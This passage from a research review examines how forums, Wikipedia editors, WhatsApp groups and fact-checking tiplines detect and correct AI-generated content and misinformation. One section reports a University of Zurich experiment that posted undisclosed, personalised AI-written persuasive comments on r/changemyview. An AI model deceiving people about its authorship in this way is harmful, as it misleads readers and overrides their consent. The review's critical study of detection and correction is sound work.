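It is unknown how often moderators are right when they judge a post to be AI-generated. Most moderators in Lloyd and colleagues' study were confident in their methods. This worried the researchers because earlier work had found that people's intuitions about AI text are wrong in predictable ways and that readers suspect some social groups more than others. Moderators also get little useful feedback, because someone whose human-written post is removed by mistake will probably protest, but so might someone who did use a chatbot.

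### From bans to labels

*AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) compared the published rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule about AI doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, and among the largest 1% of subreddits it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The researchers then used a language model to classify 4,458 AI rules from a wider set of forums, after testing its labels against their own. A rule could fall into more than one category.

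| Kind of rule | Share of AI rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | 55.2% | No AI-generated content of any kind |
| Ban with exceptions | 24.2% | No AI fan art unless a person has substantially edited it |
| Permission, often with conditions | 18.5% | AI recipes allowed if the poster makes the salsa and photographs it |
| Required label | 18.0% | The title must identify AI art and name the tool |
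| AI content only | 1.1% | Members may post only AI-generated images |

The salsa rule is unusual because it tests the content. It allows a recipe written by a chatbot, but someone has to show that the recipe produces salsa. Most of the other rules depend only on how a post was made, and few forums cite the danger of misinformation to justify them. Only 1.7% of the rules describe AI content as misleading and 0.8% as inaccurate, while 13.2% cite low quality. The rules also mention images far more often than text.

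A labelling rule depends on posters being honest. The cryptocurrency forum r/CryptoCurrency at first allowed partly AI-written posts if the author disclosed the AI use. Many authors didn't, quality fell, and the community decided on a ban. Seven of the moderators in the interview study said that AI content had decreased after their forums introduced rules. Posters may have stopped using chatbots or become better at hiding their use, and moderators would find it hard to tell which.

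Some forums may also restrict accusations of AI use. *AI Rules?* has no category for such restrictions, but it collected rules about using AI, so it could easily have missed rules about accusing others of using it. In the interviews, a moderator of a political subreddit described these accusations as a form of incivility, so an ordinary rule about politeness could cover them. r/RealOrAI requires accusers to give a reason, which gives the accused person something specific to answer. A complete ban on public accusations, by contrast, might also silence members who had found a fabricated source, unless they could report it privately.

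### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes can award the successful commenter a delta symbol, an honour on the forum. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed two of its moderators in 2023 and rated both as having low concern about AI. One expected AI to make trolling easier but thought the team could handle it.

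In April 2025, the forum's moderators disclosed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been posting AI-generated comments there to test how persuasive language models are. The researchers had used multiple accounts and tailored replies to personal attributes they inferred about individual users. They had not asked the users or the moderators for consent, and the comments broke the forum's rules.

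According to Lloyd and colleagues, members were outraged to learn of the experiment. Their reaction suggests that the community had not recognised a coordinated effort, though some members may have doubted individual comments. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university not to publish the study. The university formally warned the researchers and promised stricter oversight, but maintained that the findings were worth publishing. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts and began legal action.

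Unlike the interviews, the experiment could also provide a set of comments known to be AI-generated. The moderators published a list of the active accounts and locked their comment histories. The share of those comments that drew an accusation of AI use would give a rough estimate of how often members recognize AI-generated text, although it would miss suspicions that members kept to themselves.

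Counting the AI-written comments that members identified would measure how well they recognised AI authorship rather than false claims. A persuasive AI-written comment can contain sound arguments and accurate facts and still mislead readers into thinking they are debating a person. Checking its citations would not expose that deception.

### How Wikipedia editors check a suspicious article

Wikipedia requires its articles to rest on published sources, so editors can check a passage against them without first deciding whether AI wrote it. In 2023, a group of editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup after noticing writing that, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, was unnatural and showed clear signs of AI. They used many thousands of examples to compile a guide to these signs, including overused em dashes, promotional words such as "breathtaking" and leftover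 chatbot phrases such as "Up to my last training update".

Software now helps editors notice possible AI-generated content. Since December 2025, an automatic filter has logged edits that may contain AI-generated text, and since September 2026 it has also checked for citations that may come from AI. Another tool, which English Wikipedia turned on by default on 24 September 2026, warns users when they paste text containing a chatbot's metadata. Users can presumably avoid the warning by removing the metadata.

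Most of these signs concern whether AI wrote the text, and editors treat them as a reason to look further. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing advises against only tidying them up. Removing unusual bolding from an article with invented facts leaves those facts in place and makes the article harder to detect.

Editors next check the sources. Under Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, an editor who finds a citation to a nonexistent work removes both the citation and the content it supports. The editor then replaces questionable sources or deletes the claims that depend on them, and checks that the article accurately summarises the remaining sources. This last check takes the most time because the editor has to read the sources.

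Reading the cited source also finds errors that an editor would miss by only confirming that the source exists. Wiki Education runs programmes that bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles (5.8%), and about half of the staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing them. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information.

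There is good evidence that flagged articles deserve checking. It is less clear how much of the misrepresentation of sources AI caused, because new editors also misrepresent sources without it. Comparing the two would require reviewing unflagged articles just as carefully. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the organisation continued to use a detector called Pangram in 2026 and emailed participants whose text it flagged. Staff treat a flag as a reason for further checking, not as proof of AI use.

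### How editors remove AI-generated articles

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule, criterion G15, that lets administrators delete an AI-generated article without the usual week-long discussion if it contains certain objective signs that nobody reviewed it. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* mentions two of these signs, leftover chatbot phrases and fabricated or irrelevant citations, such as a paper on beetles in an article about computer science. Unlike a fabricated citation, which is itself false, a leftover phrase shows only that someone pasted a chatbot's answer without reading it carefully.

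Few suspicious articles are this obvious, and Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes G15's detailed conditions as seldom applicable. Editors can instead propose deletion or open a full discussion. They can also move a recent article to draft space, where its author or others can work on it outside the main encyclopedia. If the topic is worth keeping, they can rewrite the article or cut it to a few reliable sentences.

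Wikipedia's rules on using AI have also become stricter. A guideline from November 2025 said only that editors should not use large language models to generate new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a ban on using them to generate or rewrite any article content. Adair reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion before the change and that support was overwhelming. The main exceptions, both subject to further conditions, are translating articles from other language editions and basic copyediting of an editor's own writing.

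Under this ban, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a passage came from a language model can remove it without identifying a specific error. Anyone who wants to restore it must show that it complies with Wikipedia's policies. If a person has an established history of AI use, Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content also allows editors to undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one, and to propose deleting articles that the person wrote almost alone.

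The argument for a presumption against AI text is that checking text takes far longer than generating it. Wiki Education needed half its staff for a month to review 178 articles, and most Wikipedia editors are unpaid. But the presumption can also remove accurate text. Some of the flagged articles did not fail verification, and editors would have been allowed to remove those too. It also makes a mistake about authorship more serious, since an editor might delete a careful human writer's work without opening any of its sources.

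Wikipedia has some protection against mistaking human writing for AI output. Its guideline on writing articles with large language models requires more than stylistic evidence before anyone can sanction an editor, and recommends checking the editor's recent contributions and whether the text complies with content policies. Editors can also object to a proposed deletion or ask for a deleted article back. Asking the author sometimes helps. A Wikipedia information page mentions people who had created many articles and admitted using AI when asked, but it also acknowledges that the origin of a text is very often uncertain.

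### How much AI text volunteers face

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag about 1% of articles written before March 2022, when few people used language models. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4%. Subtracting the 1% of expected false positives gave an estimate of 4.4%, which the researchers call a lower bound.

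Both detectors flagged the same 45 new articles. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles independently, both would wrongly flag the same article less than once, on average, in the whole sample. Together they made about 70 mistakes on the older articles, but never the same one. Their agreement is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement among forum members, who tend to be fooled by the same pictures.

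The researchers examined these 45 articles by hand. Eight promoted businesses or other organisations, and eight pushed a viewpoint, often on a divisive political topic. One user had created five articles about Albanian history and had changed the recorded outcome of a conflict from mixed results to victory. But three articles were openly documented translations, and others were well-structured, well-cited articles by people who seemed to know their subject. The detectors could not distinguish these from the propaganda.

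Most of the 45 articles that two detectors had independently flagged already carried a warning from an editor or a bot, sometimes about AI but sometimes only about missing sources. Editors and bots had therefore caught many problems by applying Wikipedia's ordinary sourcing rules, without having to prove AI authorship. However, these articles were probably easier to notice than average, since both detectors had picked them out.

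*Machines in the Crowd?* estimated the share of AI-generated text in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. The share was marginal overall but reached 9% in some communities in some months. AI-generated posts and comments received about as much engagement as human-written ones, and in a few cases more, so readers' votes did little to filter them out. These figures and the Wikipedia estimate are at least two years old, and the current shares may be considerably higher.

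The number of articles that volunteers delete because of AI is hard to establish. Nobody appears to have published a count of deletions under G15, and such a count would omit articles that editors removed for poor sourcing without mentioning AI. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an account of editors "being overwhelmed" by reports related to language models in the months before the ban. To find out how often editors delete human-written work by mistake, someone would have to determine who wrote a sample of the deleted articles, which is the same problem the editors faced.

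## How members of chat groups correct one another

Researchers use the term social correction for telling another group member, openly or privately, that something they shared is false. Wikipedia editors can delete a passage they distrust, but in a WhatsApp group only administrators can delete other people's messages. An ordinary member who doubts a forwarded picture can reply in the group, contact the sender privately or say nothing. Speaking up may be difficult when the sender is a relative or a manager.

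*Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp* (Garimella, 2025) gives a detailed count of such corrections in Indian political groups from 2019 and early 2020. Image generators and chatbots were not yet in general use, so the findings concern rumours, miscaptioned media and crudely edited pictures.

In one group, a member announced as breaking news that the former finance minister Arun Jaitley had died. Another member told the group it was fake, and a third had seen nothing about it on television. A fourth complained that too many people in the group posted fake news, and left. The member who had corrected the news then said they were leaving too. In the exchange that Garimella reproduces, the person who posted the false news never replies.

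### How Garimella found the corrections

The study covers two sets of groups. Anyone could join the public groups, where most members were strangers who supported the same party. The private groups consisted mainly of party workers in the state of Uttar Pradesh who knew one another, so they were more like workplace chats than family chats.

| | Public groups | Private groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 725 | 417 |
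| Members | 87,013 | 30,473 |
| Search results for "fake" | 1,986 | 123 |
| Confirmed corrections | 1,250 | 84 |
| Members who made them | 860 | 78 |

Garimella began with hundreds of images already known to be misinformation and read members' replies to them. The word "fake" came up so often that the researchers searched all the messages for it, along with misspellings such as "fack" and translations into Indian languages. Annotators who knew the main languages and the local politics then read each result in context. They found the message it referred to, checked whether that message was false, and kept only the genuine corrections.

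More than a third of the search results failed this test. In many of them, a member wrote "fake" just because they disagreed with the message. Other members would have had to check the claim themselves to tell such a reply from a real correction.

The search terms covered almost 99% of the corrections that the researchers had found by hand, missing only a few sarcastic replies made with emojis or memes. But this check applies only to replies within the group. People who know each other may well prefer to correct each other in a phone call, a private message or a conversation at work, none of which appear in the group's history. The study therefore underestimates how often senders learned of a mistake. It better measures how often the other members, who had also seen the false message, could see a correction.

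### What members let pass

Members of the private groups openly corrected about 11% of the misinformation posted there. This is an estimate, because the researchers checked only a random tenth of the groups' images for misinformation. There is no comparable figure for the public groups, where corrections made up about 0.06% of all messages. That percentage would be low even if members had corrected every falsehood, since most messages are not false.

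Members' politics largely determined which falsehoods they challenged. In the private groups, Garimella found only three corrections of misinformation that suited the group's side. Members of the public groups objected to rumours that hurt their party but often did not challenge falsehoods about its opponents. The messages alone cannot show whether members believed the falsehoods they left alone or knew they were false and kept quiet.

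Members missed other falsehoods among the many messages. Some people posted half a dozen pictures or videos at once, and members never objected later if they hadn't done so immediately.

People who made corrections and people who posted misinformation were both much more active than the average member, but nobody in either set of chat groups did both. More than 80% of correctors made only one correction. Correctors tended to correct people they already exchanged messages with. Administrators made about one in five of the corrections in the private groups, although some administrators posted misinformation themselves.

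Almost half of the corrections in the private groups were polite. A typical one addressed the sender as "brother", said the message was fake and asked him to check before posting. The next most common kind was just a word or two, such as "Fake", which new messages soon pushed out of sight. Corrections rarely included evidence, though a few members pointed to the altered part of a photograph or named the town a picture really showed. Fewer than six corrections in the whole study linked to a fact-checking website, even though India had more than 25 registered fact-checking organisations.

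### What senders do after a correction

Some senders took offence. One asked what the corrector hoped to achieve and insisted that he had seen the story on television. Garimella tested whether corrections changed people's habits by comparing each corrected member's activity in the weeks before and after the correction, with other members as a control group. Corrected members posted about as often and replied about as quickly as before. In the private groups, 62% of them later posted misinformation again.

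The 62% figure is weak evidence on its own, because very active members will probably share something false again whether or not anyone corrects them. Garimella's finding that the amount of misinformation they posted did not change is stronger evidence, but this comparison rests on at most 84 corrected posts and could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Many administrators remember senders as cooperative. Shahid, Agarwal and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 32 WhatsApp administrators in India and Bangladesh for *One Style Does Not Regulate All*, 23 of whom ran private groups. Sixteen said that senders had admitted their mistakes, apologised and deleted the content. Eleven had heard excuses, such as that a virus or a child playing with the phone had sent the message. Six had faced accusations or bullying after removing hate speech or political propaganda.

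These accounts also cover spam and adult content, which senders may find harder to defend than political rumours. Administrators can delete messages and expel members, so senders have more reason to apologise to them than to ordinary members. The interviews and the message data can both be accurate, since someone who apologises may still forward another falsehood later.

### Viral messages in three countries

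Political groups during an election may be unusually argumentative or unusually disciplined. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of groups, including family, friends, study and neighbourhood chats. In 2023 and 2024, 31 men from a village in the Indian state of Jharkhand, 74 Indonesian university students and 75 people in Colombia shared data from private groups. The researchers examined 1,391 messages that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", meaning that each had passed through a chain of at least five people.

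| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral messages | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Misinformation | 158 | 53 | 64 |
| Already debunked by fact-checkers | 60 | 17 | 20 |
| Corrected by a group member | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Members corrected two of the 275 false messages, or 0.7%. Fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275, or 35%, so members could have found those answers by searching. In one story that circulated among the Indonesian students, a student died after eating chocolate on top of instant noodles. A government agency had declared the story false, but nobody in the group objected. None of the 1,391 viral messages was a fact-check.

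The 0.7% correction rate is far below the 11% in the Indian party groups, partly because the two studies measured different things. Annotators in the three-country study saw only the ten messages before and after each viral one, so they could easily have missed a correction posted an hour later in a busy group. The party workers may also have had a stronger motive to correct rumours, since some hurt their own party. The participants in the three-country study were not representative of their countries, so 0.7% is only a rough indication that visible corrections are rare and can't be used as an estimate for WhatsApp as a whole.

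### What a correction does for readers

Before India's 2019 election, WhatsApp ran full-page newspaper advertisements urging people to check what they received. *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"* (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India that tested whether corrections by ordinary users work.

The two researchers describe the design in ThePrint's *Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily*. Participants saw screenshots of invented but realistic WhatsApp group chats in which one user posted a rumour. A second user then corrected it, except in the screenshots shown to a control group. Some corrections cited an authority such as India's Election Commission or a fact-checking service such as Alt News. In others, the second user gave no evidence and just wrote something like "I don't think that's true, bro".

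Participants who saw any kind of correction were less likely to believe the rumour. Citing a source made corrections more effective in only a minority of cases, and then only slightly. Corrections worked even on beliefs tied to participants' group identities, and partisanship did not consistently weaken their effect. *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation* (Chauchard and Badrinathan, 2025) reports a later experiment with 1,600 Indians, in which a peer's correction sometimes worked better when framed in religious terms.

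*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, which found much weaker effects. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in March 2021. Participants rated real Facebook posts about COVID-19 on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". Some of the false posts had a short comment from another user calling them false, sometimes with a link to a fact-check.

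In India, corrections with a link lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts by 0.16 points, or about 11%. Corrections without one lowered it by 0.08 points, which could be due to chance. In Brazil and the United Kingdom, neither kind had a statistically significant effect on belief. Across all three countries, the difference between the two kinds could also be due to chance.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Altay and colleagues used comments under Facebook posts, whereas the earlier experiment imitated a group chat. All the false posts were about COVID-19, and British participants barely believed them in the first place, which left little belief for a correction to reduce. Neither experiment tested corrections from participants' real relatives or friends, which could have a larger or smaller effect.

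### Why corrections can work and still achieve little

The experiments and the studies of real groups measured different outcomes, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. A correction can persuade many silent readers without changing the sender's habits. In the experiments, every participant in the correction groups saw a correction, and the researchers then measured what these participants believed. In real groups, few false messages are corrected, and Garimella measured the senders' behaviour, not the beliefs of other readers.

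Corrections have little overall effect if members rarely make them. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that a correction lowers readers' belief in a falsehood by 11%, the larger of the two Indian results from the Facebook experiment. If members correct 11% of falsehoods, the average reduction across all falsehoods is about 1.2% (0.11 × 11%). If they correct only 0.7%, as in the three-country study, it is less than 0.1%. The calculation combines results from different platforms and years and assumes that everyone who sees a falsehood also sees its correction. Even so, it suggests that doubling the number of corrections would do about as much good as doubling the effect of each one. For a member who has to choose, writing "I don't think that's true" is easier than finding a source.

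Badrinathan and Chauchard warn that if any expression of disbelief makes people less likely to believe a false claim, it may also make them less likely to believe an accurate one. They also warn that political actors have reasons to "correct" accurate information. Some members were already doing something similar in 2019 when they wrote "fake" under messages they merely disliked.

Corrections may be more common in other countries. Kim (2025), in *Correcting Misinformation in Online Groups*, concludes from four South Korean studies that corrections between members are common and that those from inside the group reduce misperceptions. These studies concern online groups in general, so the contrast with India may be due as much to the kind of group as to the country.

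### Why people stay silent

Correcting someone in a group chat means contradicting them in front of the other members. Many of the administrators whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed followed an unspoken rule against correcting older relatives or senior colleagues, because doing so is considered disrespectful in India and Bangladesh. Administrators of friends' groups let falsehoods pass because they thought nobody takes WhatsApp forwards seriously. Members who had seen too much objectionable content often left the group instead of challenging it.

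Factors other than age can also make it harder to correct relatives. *Journeys of Parents with LGBTQ+ Children*, a 2026 paper, cites research in which religion, sexism and language differences had this effect. It also cites evidence that people share false stories because the stories fit their values or help maintain a relationship, whether or not they believe them. The sender may therefore take a reply that addresses only the facts as a rejection of a friendly gesture.

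Which members feel able to speak up also varies by country. Shahid and colleagues cite survey research that found older people more likely to confront misinformation in Brazil, and younger people more likely to in the United States and Singapore.

Influence within the group also matters. Jia and Zhang (2025), in *Misinformation dissemination and correction in online informal groups*, observed 12 Chinese groups, mapped the relationships in them and interviewed members. Misinformation often came from people who were central to the group's communication but not personally close to the others. The members who tried to correct it had closer ties but less influence, and correcting others put those ties at risk. Group discussion made misinformation more credible, because members repeated it and vouched for it to one another. Garimella found that people who posted misinformation were more central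 than people who corrected it in the Indian public groups, but not in the private ones.

Trust in other group members has two opposite effects. In 2019, Kuru, Campbell and colleagues surveyed 3,664 WhatsApp users in Singapore, Turkey and the United States (*Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups*, 2023). Respondents thought of the group that mattered most to them and used five-point scales to rate how much they trusted its members, how likely they were to see false information there and how often they corrected others.

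People who trusted their group more corrected its members more often. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.26 more points of correcting. It was also associated with 0.24 fewer points of perceived misinformation risk, and each point less of perceived risk was associated with 0.12 fewer points of correcting. This indirect effect offset only about 0.03 points (0.24 × 0.12) of the increase in correcting.

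This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which people kept quiet in their closest groups, but trust and closeness are different things. A woman may trust her sister enough to tell her that a video is fake and still say nothing to her father-in-law, though both are in the same family chat. The survey also relied on self-reports, and people probably remember the times they spoke up better than the times they scrolled past. Because it was conducted only once, it cannot show whether trust leads people to correct one another or whether handling corrections well builds trust within a group.

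### Less public ways to correct

Many people avoid correcting others in front of the group, because the audience causes much of the embarrassment. When a senior colleague posted something false, some administrators sent a private message so that the colleague would not lose face. In family groups, some people asked a more influential relative to step in. One man in India asked his father to talk in person to an uncle who kept posting false health advice, and the uncle stopped.

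A private message may therefore do more than a public reply to change a sender's behaviour, although nobody has compared the two in real groups. However, everyone else who saw the false message learns nothing unless the sender deletes it or posts a retraction. A public correction can inform every reader, but it can also irritate the sender, who decides whether to forward the next rumour. A member could combine the two approaches by writing to the sender first and then letting the sender tell the group.

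Public corrections seem easier in groups where members know each other less well. In one workplace group, a doctor pointed out that a message about cancer treatment was false and encouraged colleagues to check their sources before sharing health advice. The doctor had relevant expertise and did not risk a family conflict by correcting a colleague.

Agreeing in advance that members will question doubtful messages could make a correction feel less personal. Shahid and colleagues cite a British study in which informal group rules encouraged members to be vigilant about misinformation, however close they were. In *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), WhatsApp administrators used the assistant Meta AI to draft group rules, but those who ran family or friends' groups often wondered whether they needed written rules at all. One asked the assistant to remove a rule about supporting each other "through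 thick and thin" because family members took that for granted. Even without a written rule, a relative may establish the habit of questioning messages by asking "where is this from?" whenever anyone forwards something startling.

### Corrections of AI-generated content

None of these studies, including the 2026 papers on families and group rules, measures how often members of chat groups correct AI-generated misinformation, or whether such corrections work. The messages in Garimella's study and both sets of rumours in the experiments date from 2021 or earlier. The three-country study includes messages from 2024 but does not count AI-generated ones separately. Some of the administrators in India and Bangladesh mentioned AI-generated fake videos, but Shahid and colleagues do not say how the administrators dealt with those videos.

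The social obstacles probably carry over to AI-generated misinformation, because contradicting a relative is awkward however the video he shared was made. The evidence members can use to correct one another has changed more. In 2019, a member could point to a badly altered patch in a photograph or name the town where it was actually taken. A fully AI-generated picture may have no visible flaws and show no real town, so many members will only be able to say that it looks like AI.

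The Indian experiment suggests that such a statement could still lower belief. But it would probably lower belief in authentic pictures too, and even the members of r/RealOrAI wrongly flagged a third of the real items they judged. Asking for the source would raise doubt without risking a false accusation.

Even a correct warning that people accept may not undo a video's effect. Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement* describes University of Bristol research in which deepfake videos continued to influence people despite warnings that they were fake. If this also happens in chat groups, members could all agree that a video of a politician is AI-generated and still think worse of the politician. To test this, researchers would need to show people both AI-generated and authentic videos in a group chat, have another member cast doubt on some of each, and then ask viewers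 both whether they believe the video and what they think of the person shown.

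## Tiplines and fact-checking bots in chat groups

A member who doubts a forwarded video but can't show that it is fake can ask somebody outside the group. Outside help has few other ways to reach a group on an encrypted app. WhatsApp cannot read a group's messages unless a member reports them, so it cannot attach a warning to a false one. It can label messages that people have forwarded many times and limit how widely they spread. *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?* (Vaid, 2025) quotes the company as saying that its limits cut the spread of "highly forwarded" messages by over 70%. But the limits slow accurate messages as much as false ones and don't help members tell them apart.

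Tiplines check messages that users forward to them. They can check messages from encrypted chats because encryption does not stop recipients from forwarding what they receive.

### From a forwarded message to an answer

The user forwards the message to the tipline's number, and software looks for an earlier check of the same item. For images, it can compare hashes, which are short codes used to recognise copies, and treat two pictures as the same if their codes differ in only a few places. For text, a language model can turn each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if the wording or language differs. If the software finds a match, the user gets the existing fact-check immediately. Otherwise, the user has to wait until a person checks the message and publishes an answer.

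Matching works well for an AI-generated video that goes viral, because most people forward copies of the same file. It works less well when someone generates a new version for every group, since each version may look like a new item. Software that compares only the pictures will also return the wrong answer if a fact-checker has confirmed that a photograph is authentic and somebody later forwards it with a false caption.

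In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, Shahi and Hale (2025) measured how long fact-checkers took to check new claims, using 580 text messages that 451 people sent between March and May 2021 to tiplines run by members of a consortium of Indian fact-checking organisations. Fact-checks were published an average of 2.92 days after someone first submitted the claim. Fact-checkers finished about 94% of claims within four days, but some took weeks. Claims in English took 2.15 days on average, and those in Telugu, a language with fewer fact-checkers, took 3.2 days.

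Fact-checkers rated 105 of the 580 messages false, 33 partly false and 58 true. The other 384, or 66%, got no verdict, mostly because they were out of scope, inconclusive or too vague to check. One person asked for the capital of India, and others sent reminders about earlier questions, apparently without realising that a person had to answer them. All the messages were text and predate today's image and video generators, so the waiting times are only a rough guide to how long a suspected deepfake would take to check.

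The organisations that do this work are also short of money. According to Reporters' Lab (2026), three-quarters of the more than 100 fact-checkers in an International Fact-Checking Network survey said they were financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year. With fewer staff, they can still use software to answer repeated questions, but they will take longer to check new claims.

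### What tiplines find early

Tiplines also show fact-checkers what is circulating in chats they can't see. *Checkpoint*, a project led by the Indian organisation PROTO, ran one during the country's 2019 general election. It received 157,995 messages in four months, of which 82,676 were unique, according to *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021).

*Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* compares messages sent to a tipline with those that circulated in large public WhatsApp groups over the same period. The tipline had received 67% of the images shared more than 100 times in the public groups, but only 23% of the text messages shared that often. Although 23% is low, only 10% of equally popular text messages (12 of 119) matched anything that Indian fact-checkers had published or any tweet they had checked. Fact-checkers mostly looked for claims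 on open platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, so they missed much of what people were reading on WhatsApp.

About half of the images that the researchers could match appeared in a public group before anyone sent them to the tipline. But among the most-shared 10%, around 80% went to the tipline first. These had probably been circulating in private chats, where somebody became suspicious before the images reached the large groups. Three-quarters of the sets of similar images sent to the tipline never appeared in the public groups, which also suggests that the tipline was receiving material from smaller chats.

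This is good evidence that tiplines can detect viral content early, at least during an election and with an advertising campaign behind them, but it does not show that they stop misinformation. The researchers did not have the fact-checks, so they could not tell how much of the popular content was false or when users got answers. If a false image reaches the tipline a day before it goes viral and the check takes three days, detecting it early does little to help the people who see it first.

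The findings may also be less favourable for AI-generated content. People send a tipline only what they doubt, and they may have less reason to doubt a convincing synthetic video than the rumours and crudely edited pictures of 2019.

### Why the answer may never reach the group

A tipline replies only to the person who asked, so the rest of the group doesn't see the answer unless that person posts it, and many people don't. Agarwal, Shahid and Vashistha (2024), in *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups*, cite earlier research in which users kept fact-checks to themselves to avoid confronting friends and relatives. A tipline gives its users evidence, but they still face the same social difficulty as any other member who wants to correct someone they know.

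Vaid interviewed a 19-year-old in Mumbai whose family removed him from its group chat for pointing out disinformation. Another young Indian left her family's group after she and others had repeatedly fact-checked an uncle without changing what he posted.

Shahi and Hale cite research in which WhatsApp users often reshared corrections they had received from someone close to them. Users have no such tie to a tipline, so its answer may spread further once a trusted member of the group has posted it. The first member to post it has the hardest task, because they must share a correction that didn't come from someone close to them.

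One proposal is a phone app that would warn group members about known false images, so that nobody would have to speak up. The app would store a list of hashes of these images and check incoming images against it on the phone, without sending the message to anyone. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* estimates that this matching could identify up to 40% of the shares of potential misinformation in public groups, assuming that fact-checkers choose the right items and check them quickly. The app would miss newly generated images because they would not be on the list.

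### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

In March 2024, just before India's general election, a group of fact-checking organisations called the Misinformation Combat Alliance opened a WhatsApp tipline specifically for AI-generated content. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) runs the tipline, which accepts audio and video but not still images.

In *Year of elections*, the unit's head, Raina, describes the procedure. A bot asks the user for the file, and the unit reviews it. If anything suggests AI, staff run several detectors. If at least three of them indicate AI manipulation, the unit asks outside forensic and detection specialists to analyze the file. It then publishes a report and sends it to the user.

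Requiring three detectors to agree saves the specialists' time, but how strict the rule is depends on how many detectors the unit runs. The table shows the chance that a file reaches the specialists if the detectors make mistakes independently. The rates in the first column are invented.

| Chance that each detector flags the file | At least three of five flag it | At least three of ten flag it |
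|---|---|---|
| 10% (an authentic recording) | 0.9% | 7% |
| 30% (a synthetic voice under loud music) | 16% | 62% |
| 70% (a clear synthetic voice) | 84% | 99.8% |

Five detectors would send very few authentic recordings to the specialists, but they would also miss most of the synthetic voices obscured by music. Ten detectors would catch far more of those voices but send about eight times as many authentic recordings for review. Detectors trained on similar data probably make some of the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

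The middle row matters because the unit received many videos with synthetic soundtracks. Raina reports that detectors have more trouble with AI-generated speech when it is mixed with noise or music, and listeners have no visual flaws, such as blurred lips or odd teeth, to check. The unit has since added a specialised audio detector from the Swiss company Aurigin.ai. The company puts the detector's accuracy at 97.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Aurigin.ai integration to boost audio analysis for deepfake detection collaboration*. That figure does not show how well the detector handles a recording that dozens of people have compressed and forwarded.

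Detectors also disagree. *What is the DAU* (2026), by Tattle, the Indian group that builds the unit's software, says contradictory results made some of the unit's files difficult to classify. A person then has to decide which result to trust, and the specialists are most useful in these cases. However, under the three-detector rule, a file that only two detectors flag would not automatically reach them.

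The unit checks whether AI made or altered a file, not whether the claim in it is true. Real footage with a false date would pass its tests. To avoid misleading users in such cases, the unit includes its partner organisations' fact-checks in the reports it sends. Biometric Update lists 11 fact-checking partners and six detection and forensics partners, and says that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, supports the unit. The alliance now calls itself the Trusted Information Alliance.

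Few figures on the unit's work are available. Raina wrote of "hundreds" of unique audio and video files in the first months, most of them videos. Tattle's *Annual Report* says that more than 10,000 people, including fact-checkers, had used the chatbot by February 2025. The number of users doesn't show how many unique files the unit received, because many people may send the same video and others may open the chat without sending anything. Neither account gives the share of files that proved to be AI-generated or how long users waited for an answer. Without the waiting time, readers cannot tell whether reports usually arrive while people are still sharing the video.

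Tattle has organised the unit's records for public release, which could let other researchers calculate both numbers. The share would still cover only files that someone already suspected were AI-generated.

The unit also posts its findings to a WhatsApp Channel, a one-way feed that anyone can follow, as *MCA’s WhatsApp tipline trusted to combat AI-generated misinformation* explains. Followers can learn that a video is fake without asking. Members of a chat group see the finding only if they follow the channel or someone forwards it to them.

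### Bots that answer in front of everyone

In Taiwan, a project called Cofacts relies on volunteers to check suspicious messages. People forward a message to its account on LINE, Taiwan's most popular messaging app. If the message matches one in the Cofacts database, a bot returns the replies that volunteers have written. If not, the user can add it to the database for volunteers to examine. Anyone can write a reply, and other users can rate it. People therefore use Cofacts like a tipline, but volunteers work out the answers as they would on a forum. Cofacts can draw on more people than a tipline with a small professional staff can, but a message that interests no volunteer may wait indefinitely for a reply.

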